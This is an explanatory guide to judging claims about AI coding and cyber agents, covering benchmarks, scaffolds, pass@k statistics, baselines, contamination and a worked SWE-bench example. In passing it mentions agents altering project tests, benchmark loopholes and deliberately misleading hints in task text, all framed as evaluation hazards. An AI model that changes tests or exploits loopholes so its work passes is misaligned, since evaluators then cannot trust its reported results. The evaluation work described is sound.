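# How to establish what AI coding and cyber agents can do: benchmarks, baselines and evidence

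## What a capability claim says and what it is compared with

AI coding agents are programs that write and repair software with little human help. Given a description of a bug or a wanted feature, an agent reads the code, edits it, runs it and returns a change. Cyber agents work through security tasks in the same step-by-step way, such as finding a weakness in a server and using it to break in. Most public evidence about both kinds of agent is the percentage of tasks they complete on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. AI companies use these percentages to promote new models, and other companies use them to choose tools. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that many of the leaderboards behind these percentages do not deserve that trust.

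Capability claims are usually worded as "model X scores Y", which attributes the score to the model alone, but hardly any tests of coding and cyber agents run a model by itself.

### Model, scaffold and agent

A model is a trained system that takes in text and produces text. Some of that text describes actions, such as opening a file or running a command, which the model cannot carry out itself. The scaffold is ordinary software that carries out these actions, returns the results to the model, trims the record of the work when it grows too long, and ends the run. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the two together. Many writers call the scaffold a "harness", but it is different from a grading harness, which is the program that applies an agent's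 answer to a test task and checks it.

Scaffolds vary a great deal. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds. One gave the model no tools to call on its own, while another offered 37 kinds of action. Some followed a fixed series of steps, and others explored a branching tree of candidate repairs.

How much the scaffold changes the score depends on which scaffolds are compared. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold built around file retrieval and 28.3% with a better one. Recent comparisons find much smaller differences. In Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one on the same 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral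 one. With only 80 tasks, though, the Opus results are consistent with anything from a 10-point deficit to a 7.5-point lead for Anthropic's scaffold.

Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model stayed within 8 percentage points of each other, but the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that customers pay for) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A primitive scaffold can ruin a good model's score, but the choice between mature scaffolds may mainly affect cost.

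### Instances, verifiers and reference solutions

SWE-bench is the best-known family of coding benchmarks. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294. Each became an instance, meaning one task with its starting files and tests. The agent gets the text of a bug report or feature request and a copy of the project as it stood before the change, but not the tests.

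Those tests are the verifier, the check that determines whether an attempt passes. At least one of them fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. Others, a median of 51 per instance, already pass and must still pass afterward, so a repair that breaks something else counts as a failure. The human programmer's original change is called the reference solution, or gold patch. It averages 33 lines, in projects that average 438,000 lines. An agent doesn't have to reproduce it, because any change that passes the tests counts. The gold patch proves that the instance has a solution the verifier will accept.

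Security puzzles have a simpler verifier. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent passes if it returns that string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) points out that this makes grading easy but very coarse, because an agent that got nearly all the way scores the same as one that never started.

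When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of it. In 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators worked with 93 developers to screen 1,699 instances, rejected 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on that version in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro. By July, OpenAI had estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Cyber testing meanwhile grew in scale. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the progression from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag tasks and then to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a long attack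 made up of many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A capture-the-flag task exercises one skill at a time, typically on a handful of machines that can all reach each other, and Ghanem wanted tests with realistic networks, false trails and defenders' monitoring tools.

### What "model X scores Y" leaves out

A claim that a model scores Y per cent means that a specific configuration of it succeeded Y per cent of the time on a specific task set, under a given scoring rule and over a given number of runs. Y can change if any of these four changes, even when the named model is the same.

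The configuration covers the exact version of the model, the scaffold, and the limits on tokens, time and hardware. Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs when AISI first tested it. A newer checkpoint, which is a later state of the same model under the same name, finished in 6 of 10 when AISI tested it later. Ten runs is a small sample, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed. Hardware also affects scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a 6-point gap between its best- and worst-resourced machine setups.

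The task set can matter more than all of that. With its best-performing scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. The same model scored higher because OpenAI had removed unfair or impossible tasks, and the mix had also shifted somewhat towards easier ones. Task sets can also differ under the same benchmark name. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the independent research group Epoch AI, covers only the 484 of 500 instances that work on Epoch AI's machines.

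Some publishers give most of this information. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the company's account of its own benchmark, lists the model and scaffold for each result. It reports 640 scored runs from eight model-scaffold pairs on ten tasks.

### One run or several

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a score also depends on how many tries the agent gets at each instance. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds.

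Suppose that each run at a bug succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the probability that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is about 83%. A developer could accurately report either 30% (pass@1) or 83% (pass@5) for the same agent and the same bug, provided the figure was labelled correctly.

This arithmetic holds for one instance but not for a benchmark's average. An agent may average 30% because it always solves three instances in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case its pass@5 is still 30%. Real agents fall between this case and one where every instance is equally hard. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2%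 with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved practically all of them with a hundred samples.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Take n runs of an instance, where n is at least k, count the c that succeed, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include a success. Averaging over the instances gives the benchmark's figure. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the 30% calculation above, and it comes out too low on average. With 3 successes in 10 runs the shortcut gives 83% for pass@5 and the proper estimate is 92%.

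When pass@k is used for coding work, somebody has to find the good run among the k. In the same experiments, an improved Codex produced at least one correct answer in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers kept only the answer with the highest model confidence, the figure fell to 44.5%. Pass@k fits attack tasks fairly well because an intruder usually knows when a break-in has worked. It fits less well when a team has to review five patches to find the one that works. For agents that must be right every time, Anthropic suggests pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

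### Kinds of baseline

No percentage is high or low by itself. It needs a baseline, another result to read it against.

The simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. It should score zero, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports otherwise for τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' airline bookings and shop orders. An agent that quits at once scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. In some tasks the right response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. A score of 45% on the airline tasks would be much less impressive to a reader who knew that doing nothing scores 38%. On SWE-bench, doing nothing should score zero, because every instance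 includes a test that fails until someone changes the code.

An earlier model is the natural baseline for a claim of progress. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model in AISI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A control model is an older or weaker model given the same test at the same time. If it does about as well as the new model, the result doesn't show progress, because either the new model is no better or the test doesn't detect the difference.

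A company that sells a scaffold should want to compare its product with the same model in a simpler scaffold. The SWE-bench team maintains such a baseline by running every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model only a command line. The amount by which a commercial agent outscores this baseline, with the same model on the same instances, is a fair first estimate of what its scaffold adds.

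A rival's published score is free to use but is often the weakest baseline, because the rival may have run a different test under the same name. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon's reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite. They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and found that none disclosed what its runs had cost. A single auditor did the scoring, so the finer grades may be debatable, but checking whether a paper reports a cost takes little judgment.

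Agents are also compared with people, often using estimates of how long a task would take a person, which are weaker evidence than measured results. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human 20 hours. The developers who screened SWE-bench judged how long each repair would take an engineer who could work out the solution, and OpenAI warned that a typical engineer would probably not solve every instance. Public capture-the-flag contests provide firmer evidence, because hundreds of people may have attempted the same puzzle. But as Ghanem notes, contestants also post their solutions online, where a model may have read them.

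### An invented example: 62% of 50 bugs

A fictional company announces that its agent fixed 31 of 50 bugs, or 62%. All the numbers in this example are also made up.

The meaning of a 62% success rate on 50 bugs depends on how hard the bugs were. Suppose 40 would each take an engineer less than 15 minutes and ten would each take an afternoon. The agent might have fixed 30 of the short ones (75%) and one of the long ones (10%). For a buyer whose backlog consists of afternoon-long bugs, the 10% is more relevant. It also matters how the company chose the 50 bugs. If someone selected them from a set of 200 after seeing the results, the 62% is close to worthless as evidence of what the agent can do.

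If a company's product fixes 31 of 50 bugs and a free scaffold with a widely available model fixes 29 of the same 50, the product fixes only two more than the free agent. If the free agent fixes 12, the product is a clear improvement, even if nobody knows how hard the bugs were. A baseline on the same bugs is therefore probably more useful than any description of their difficulty.

The meaning of the 62% depends on how many attempts the agent got at each bug. If the company counted a bug as fixed when any of five runs succeeded, 62% is a pass@5 figure. The success rate for a single run (pass@1) could be as low as 18%, if all the bugs were equally hard for the agent, or as high as 62%, if it fixed 31 of them on every run and never fixed the rest.

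An agent's cost rises with the number of attempts. At $20 a run, five runs at each of 50 bugs cost $5,000, or about $161 for each of the 31 bugs fixed, not counting patch review. An engineer paid $100 an hour costs $25 for a bug that takes 15 minutes to fix.

The result also depends on who or what judged the fixes. It could have been tests that the agent never saw, another model, the company's own engineers, or the agent itself reporting that it had finished. Tests are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid repair that takes an unexpected form. Engineers notice more, but the company's engineers work for the seller. If an outside reviewer would accept only 24 of the 31 patches, the figure falls to 48%.

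With those answers, the company could make a claim that a buyer can use, such as "We drew 50 bugs at random from last year's closed reports and gave our agent, with these versions of the model and scaffold, one run and at most $20 for each bug. It fixed 31, according to hidden tests and an outside engineer, and the free agent fixed 19 under the same limits."

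## Choosing a benchmark for the claim

The fictional company drew its tasks from its own bug reports. Most real claims rest on a benchmark someone else built, which costs less and lets outsiders compare the result with other systems. Many are available. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues checked their new coding tasks for overlap with 93 public datasets of software engineering tasks. The choice of benchmark can also change the result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, ranks third on one recent coding benchmark and sixth on another.

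### What makes a benchmark suitable

A benchmark has to test the skill that the claim is about. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, gives each model a basic solve rate, which ignores the design of the code, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which takes it into account. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 on tasteful solves by 29.1% to 15.9%, while GPT-5.5 led on basic solves by 56.8% to 46.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have truthfully advertised that its model beat the other's on this benchmark. The tasteful rate is more relevant to a team that will maintain the code for years, and the basic rate to a team that needs a throwaway script.

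A benchmark should include some tasks that the best systems still fail. Once they pass nearly everything, the benchmark is saturated and can't show which of them is better. The same problem arises when scores bunch together well below 100%, or when the tasks are so hard that every system scores zero.

The answers should not be public, because a model may have learned them in training or an agent may look them up during the test. Somebody should also have audited the verifier, preferably not its maker. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken, which would leave roughly 512 sound tasks out of the 731 public ones. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, so at least about 75 of those would be tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

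Finally, a score needs comparable results, meaning scores for other systems on the same tasks under the same rules.

### Why the best-known benchmarks are the most exposed

The benchmarks with the most published baselines are usually also the ones whose answers are most exposed and whose top scores have the least room to rise. As developers report more results on a benchmark, its tasks and gold patches spread across the internet and into training data, developers learn what kinds of tasks it contains, and the top scores climb. SWE-bench Verified has baselines going back to 2024, but every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce gold patches or exact problem details for some of its tasks.

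New private benchmarks protect their answers but are hard for outsiders to check. All the tasks in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from June 2026, are secret, and its makers offer to run it for companies that create models. A buyer can't inspect the tasks or try another agent on them. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues compromised by publishing 24 of the 100 tasks with their graders and keeping the other 76 private, so outsiders can examine a sample.

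Anyone who can run the tests can get around the conflict fairly well by running a control model alongside their own agent on a fresh benchmark, though this roughly doubles the cost. The old benchmarks are still useful for checking the test setup. If a well-known model scores far below its published figure on one of them, something in the setup is probably wrong.

### The SWE-bench family

The full SWE-bench, built by academic researchers, has 2,294 instances. Its two smaller versions are Verified, with 500 instances, and Lite, with 300, for people who want a cheaper run. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the format beyond Python. SWE-bench Multimodal covers visual software, where the problem may be visible on the screen.

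SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Its 1,865 tasks are longer and closer to the work of a large company. Of these, 731 are public, and the rest are in a held-out set and a commercial set, so a "SWE-bench Pro score" can refer to quite different tests. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that tracks the scores, lists three leading results from June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% in Anthropic's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public tasks in Scale AI's standard setup, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1% on the commercial tasks. The page attributes the spread to scaffolds and task sets, but the models also differ, so these results don't show how much each factor contributed.

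Scores in this family quickly neared the maximum. On Verified, GPT-4o's 33.2% was a strong result in 2024. By June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected from Anthropic's system card. That leaves about 22 of the 500 tasks unsolved. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, so the newer model solved about eight more tasks.

Scores also rose on Pro, and they rose faster. OpenAI reports that the top score on the public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Pro could still separate models in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July because of the broken tasks, not because scores were too close to the maximum.

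Neither Verified nor Pro is now a good choice for the strongest models. Verified can still be a good choice for a small, cheap model that scores 40% on it, because the model has plenty of room to improve and there are years of published scores to compare it with. However, the model's training data may also have included the answers.

### Newer coding benchmarks

The successors differ mainly in where their tasks come from and what counts as success. The scores below are from models older than those announced in November 2026 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the current best scores may be higher.

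Huang, Lee, Tng and Ge wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch so that the answers would not be public. The benchmark has 113 tasks in 91 code repositories, with hand-written verifiers that test what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. The launch page, *DeepSWE*, showed clear gaps between models in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 70%, GPT-5.4 at 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 54%. By September the leaders had hardly moved and the others had mostly caught up. In the results table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, six models score between 67.4% and 74.1% on version 1.1. Either the models have become equally good at this kind of task, or faults in the remaining tasks are holding all of them back.

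The same table shows that a model's rank can change from one benchmark to another. Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks come from software engineering and other fields. On version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last with 19.1%, although it is second on DeepSWE with 73.8%. A buyer who saw only the DeepSWE scores would think it was nearly the best of the six. The version number matters here too, because R&D World listed a score of 88.0% for Mythos 5 on version 2.1 as recently as June.

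ExpertCrowd-SWE also uses new tasks. It comes from Toptal, which hires out freelance engineers and so has an interest in showing what its experts can do. Each task is a short change request, with a median of 148 words, for a project that the task's author knows well, but the reference solutions change a median of 471 lines. An attempt can earn partial credit, but breaking certain rules limits the score or reduces it to zero. For example, some tasks forbid the agent from changing the project's own tests.

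In runs from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%. The gap between the top two is small enough to be chance. These scores include partial credit, so they are easy to misread as success rates. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. Toptal also selected the final tasks because current models found them hard, so the benchmark is good at ranking strong models but poor at predicting how often an agent will succeed at ordinary work. The scores of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash span 0.9 points on DeepSWE and 34.8 points here, though the two benchmarks also differ in scoring and scaffolds.

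FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 private tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. One task requires a new function that handles every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long message and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so a test suite that checked only the output would have passed the attempt. FrontierCode failed it because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those messages.

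When FrontierCode launched on June 8, 2026, the best score on its 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%. Within days, Fable 5 had scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In OpenAI's September table, Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all score about 53% on the 100 hardest tasks in version 1.1, within 0.2 points of one another. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what the benchmark rewards, although OpenAI says it did not tune the wording for the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so a new score may not be comparable with any of these.

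Cognition also does business with the companies whose models it ranks. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote the benchmark, praises Fable 5 in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement. Since he has endorsed both models, there is no obvious reason to suspect him of favouring either. A comparison between Cognition's own agent, Devin, and other companies' agents would deserve more suspicion.

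Real-SWE uses private code that Specific Labs licensed from working companies. In one task, the agent must repair a billing system so that each business charges the right tax. Few benchmarks come closer to what a company would want from a coding agent, but this one has only ten tasks. Each model attempts each task eight times, so Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra, 38.8% to 33.8%, is a difference of four runs out of 80. The results are better evidence that the work is hard for every model than that Fable 5.1 does it best.

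ProgramBench is a benchmark for claims about how long an agent can keep going without help. Meta, which also develops AI models, created it, and Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes it. The agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. It has up to six hours and a thousand steps, with no internet access. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database program SQLite, and a task counts as solved only if the agent's code passes every test. Vetto has built a separate set of 50 tasks in the same format, with more checks for duplicate tests and loopholes.

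ProgramBench also shows that a model's safeguards can spoil a test. Anthropic's safeguards redirected some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. A score published for Fable 5 would therefore have measured, at least partly, a different model.

FrontierSWE has even longer tasks. Version 2, dated September 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. In one, the agent has to rebuild the version-control program git in another programming language. Running every task five times could take up to 3,400 hours of agent time per model, which is more than many buyers can manage.

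### Single-task cyber suites

Cyber benchmarks have become saturated in much the same way. Cybench is an academic set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past contests. CyberGym, also academic, is much larger and uses known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent gets a description of a flaw and has to trigger it. OpenAI's cybersecurity table for GPT-6 Astra includes neither benchmark.

The table does include ExploitBench, where the agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100% in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models' training data might have included these old vulnerabilities, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities that became known between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol scored 5.5%.

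The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't show how much Astra had memorised, because the newer targets may have been harder. The newer set is still far more informative about the difference between the models. Astra appears to be about a quarter better than Sol on the old set, but it succeeds seven times as often on the newer one, a difference that the ceiling on the old set had hidden.

Other suites in the table still leave room for higher scores. ExploitGym tests a similar skill to ExploitBench, and Astra succeeded in 42.4% of its tasks, compared with 30.3% for Sol. SRE-Bench tests working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so the benchmark will probably not remain useful for long. OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards that apply to the public product. Those scores are suitable for judging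 how dangerous the model could be, but the model would refuse some of the work for a security team with an ordinary account.

FrontierCyber goes further by using current, real software and hardware as targets. It comes from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes work done with OpenAI. The agent gets a goal that the testers can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. While working on them, Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system.

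Irregular sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra clearly improved on Sol. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on everything below Elite. Irregular's difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models, so "39% on Hard" is less impressive than it sounds.

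The zeros are also hard to interpret. A FrontierCyber challenge may have no solution if the target is secure, whereas a SWE-bench instance comes with a gold patch. The targets also change as their makers fix flaws, including those the agents find. Irregular therefore gave both models the same snapshot of the benchmark, but a later score on a different snapshot would not be directly comparable.

Irregular's smaller Atomic suite shows why it is useful to report results for each skill separately. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, where Sol had already reached 94%, so that part of the suite can't measure further improvement. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so there was almost no improvement despite plenty of room for it. For longer attacks, Irregular has ten multi-stage scenarios, on which the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, and the UK's AISI uses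 its own tasks and cyber ranges.

### Matching claims to benchmarks

A company that makes several of the claims below needs several benchmarks, because a good score on one says little about the others.

| Claim | Suitable benchmark | What to publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| A small, cheap model can fix reported bugs in Python projects | SWE-bench Verified | Scores of similar models in the same scaffold |
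| An agent can make large changes in an unfamiliar codebase | ExpertCrowd-SWE | The share of runs with full credit |
| An agent writes code that maintainers would accept | FrontierCode | The version, the subset of tasks and any added instructions |
| An agent can work alone for many hours | ProgramBench or FrontierSWE | The time limit, and whether a weaker model took over at any point |
| A model can find and exploit flaws in current software | FrontierCyber | Results by difficulty, an older model's score on the same snapshot, and whether safeguards were on |

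## How a SWE-bench evaluation is run

In a SWE-bench evaluation, an agent first works on each instance and returns a patch, a text file listing the lines to remove and add. The grading harness then applies each patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests. Most of the money is spent on the agent's work. Grading needs no model, and SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* puts the time for all 300 Lite instances at about 30 minutes on a 16-core machine, so it is practical to grade the same patches several times.

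### From a bug report to an instance

On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept, or "merge". Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue and it edited the project's tests. This left 11,407 candidates out of 93,139 pull requests.

A program then divided each pull request by file path. Changes to test files became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch. The task description combines the issue's title and text with any comments posted before work on the pull request began. It leaves out later comments because they might give away the solution. The instance also records the saved version of the project that the pull request started from, so anyone can restore the code as it was before the fix.

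Next, the researchers ran the tests twice, once on the old code with the test patch added and once with the gold patch added as well. Every later verdict is based on the fail-to-pass tests, which failed the first time and passed the second, and the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times.

A candidate needed at least one fail-to-pass test to be included. The researchers also discarded candidates whose tests call a function that only the gold patch creates, since an agent could not guess its name. OpenAI later found an instance of this kind that the filter had missed. After these filters and installation failures, 2,294 instances remained. The median instance has one fail-to-pass test, so the verdict on the requested change often depends on a single test.

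Newer datasets use the same before-and-after check. For example, *MEnvAgent* (2026), which builds such tasks automatically, keeps only tasks whose tests fail before the fix and pass after it.

### What the agent sees and returns

Old code needs old libraries, so the harness runs each instance in a Docker container, an isolated package containing a program and the system files and libraries it depends on. The agent usually works in a similar container. Epoch AI gives its containers no network access and deletes the project's version history from after the issue, because it contains the human fix.

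The agent's copy of the repository includes the project's existing tests, which it can run, but not the test patch. Epoch AI's prompt states the token budget, describes the tools and tells the agent not to modify the tests. Without that last instruction, an agent might rename a method and update the tests to match. Its code would be consistent but would fail the evaluation, because the harness uses the project's own tests.

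SWE-bench also stores hints taken from developers' comments, but Jimenez and colleagues did not show them to the models. Small changes to the issue text can change scores a lot. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced any suggested fix or diagnosis in SWE-bench Verified issues with a plausible but wrong one, and left the code and tests alone. GPT-5.5's score fell from 80.5% to 64.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 90.0% to 75.5%. Scores from runs with added hints or rewritten issues are therefore not comparable with standard SWE-bench scores.

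Most agents edit the files directly, and the scaffold then produces the patch with the command `git diff`. The tester collects the patches in a file with one line per instance, and each line contains the instance's ID, the model's name and the patch. In 2023 the models had to write patches themselves and often got the format wrong. In one setup Claude 2 produced 2,281 patches, but only 988 could be applied, and 302 of those needed automatic repair first.

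### How the harness reaches a verdict

In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, the harness takes these steps for each patch:

1. It restores the project to the version before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the test patch.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If that fails, it tries to repair the formatting and applies the patch again.
4. It runs the test files and records whether each test passed.
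5. It compares the results with the instance's two lists of tests.

The instance counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that passes nine of ten fail-to-pass tests scores the same as one that passes none. The benchmark score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{resolved instances}}{\text{all instances}} \times 100\%$$

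On SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 instances, each one is worth 0.2 percentage points.

### A worked example: django__django-11099

The ID contains the pull request number and the name of the project, Django, a Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text.

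Django has two username checks, one for basic English letters (ASCII) and one for letters from any alphabet (Unicode). Both used the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`. A regular expression is a pattern that text must match. Here `^` marks the start, the square brackets list the permitted characters, the `+` after them allows one or more, and `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so "alice" followed by a newline passes the check. The symbol `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. The gold patch substitutes it in both places:

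```diff
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'

 class UnicodeUsernameValidator
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Django has a test for each check. In a later version of the test file, which Debian republishes as *test_validators.py*, both tests pass only if a username ending in a newline causes an error. The old code accepts such a username, so both tests fail until someone fixes the bug. The same file tests unrelated features, such as the rejection of short passwords, and those tests should pass before and after the fix.

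Grosse had suggested a slightly different fix, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, which also replaces the start symbol. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent that made this change in both checks. Its patch differs from the gold patch on both edited lines, but `^` and `\A` behave identically in this code, so the patch accepts the same usernames and passes the same tests. The agent's own first two test scripts crashed because they lacked Django's settings. The third showed that the new expression rejected a newline, but the agent never showed that the old one accepted it.

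A plausible wrong patch fixes only one of the checks:

```diff
 class UnicodeUsernameValidator
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A standard Django site uses the Unicode check, so a developer who tried this patch by hand would probably think the bug was gone, but the ASCII test would still fail. Wu and colleagues planted misleading advice for this bug, which was to strip the newline in the login form and leave the checks alone. A patch that followed this advice would fail both tests, because they call the checks directly.

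Under the harness's rules, the patches get these verdicts:

| Patch | ASCII test | Unicode test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | Pass | Pass | Resolved |
| `\A` and `\Z` in both checks | Pass | Pass | Resolved |
| `\Z` in the Unicode check only | Fail | Pass | Unresolved |
| Newline stripped in the login form | Fail | Fail | Unresolved |
| Empty patch | Not run | Not run | Empty, so not resolved |

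This instance illustrates the procedure well but is a poor test of a strong model. Grosse's report contains a working fix and names the file to change, and OpenAI got Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the gold patch from only the instance's ID.

### Checks to make before running an agent

Three checks show whether the harness works on the tester's own machines, and none of them uses a model.

The gold patch must pass on every instance. The SWE-bench harness has a setting that grades the gold patches as if an agent had submitted them. If a gold patch fails, the usual cause is the setup. Epoch AI found tests that needed network access and projects that were incompatible with the library versions listed for them. A correct solution from an agent would probably fail on such an instance too, and the tester would wrongly blame the model.

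A patch that fixes nothing must fail the evaluation. Submitting an empty patch to SWE-bench does not test this, because the harness counts the patch as empty without running any tests, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*. A tester who submits 500 empty patches will get a score of zero even if every test is broken. A patch that makes an irrelevant change, such as adding a stray text file, is a better check. The harness will then run the tests, and at least one should fail on every instance.

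Grading the same patch repeatedly must give the same verdict, so the tester grades each patch several times and looks for verdicts that change. Each repeat needs a new run name, because the harness saves verdicts by run name and instance ID. If the tester reuses a run name, the harness returns the saved verdicts without running anything, even if the patch has changed, so matching verdicts are not evidence that the grading is consistent.

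Repeating the grading a few times will catch only the least reliable tests. If a test fails at random one time in ten, it will pass all three of three gradings about 73% of the time (0.9³). It also helps to run the repeats with as many parallel instances as the real evaluation, since slow tests can exceed their time limit on an overloaded machine.

Testers should repeatedly grade other patches as well as the gold patch. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) replays other patches that had already passed, including in setups that work without a network. Some of these setups store only the libraries that the gold patch needs, so a correct patch that needs another library would fail even though the gold patch passes every time.

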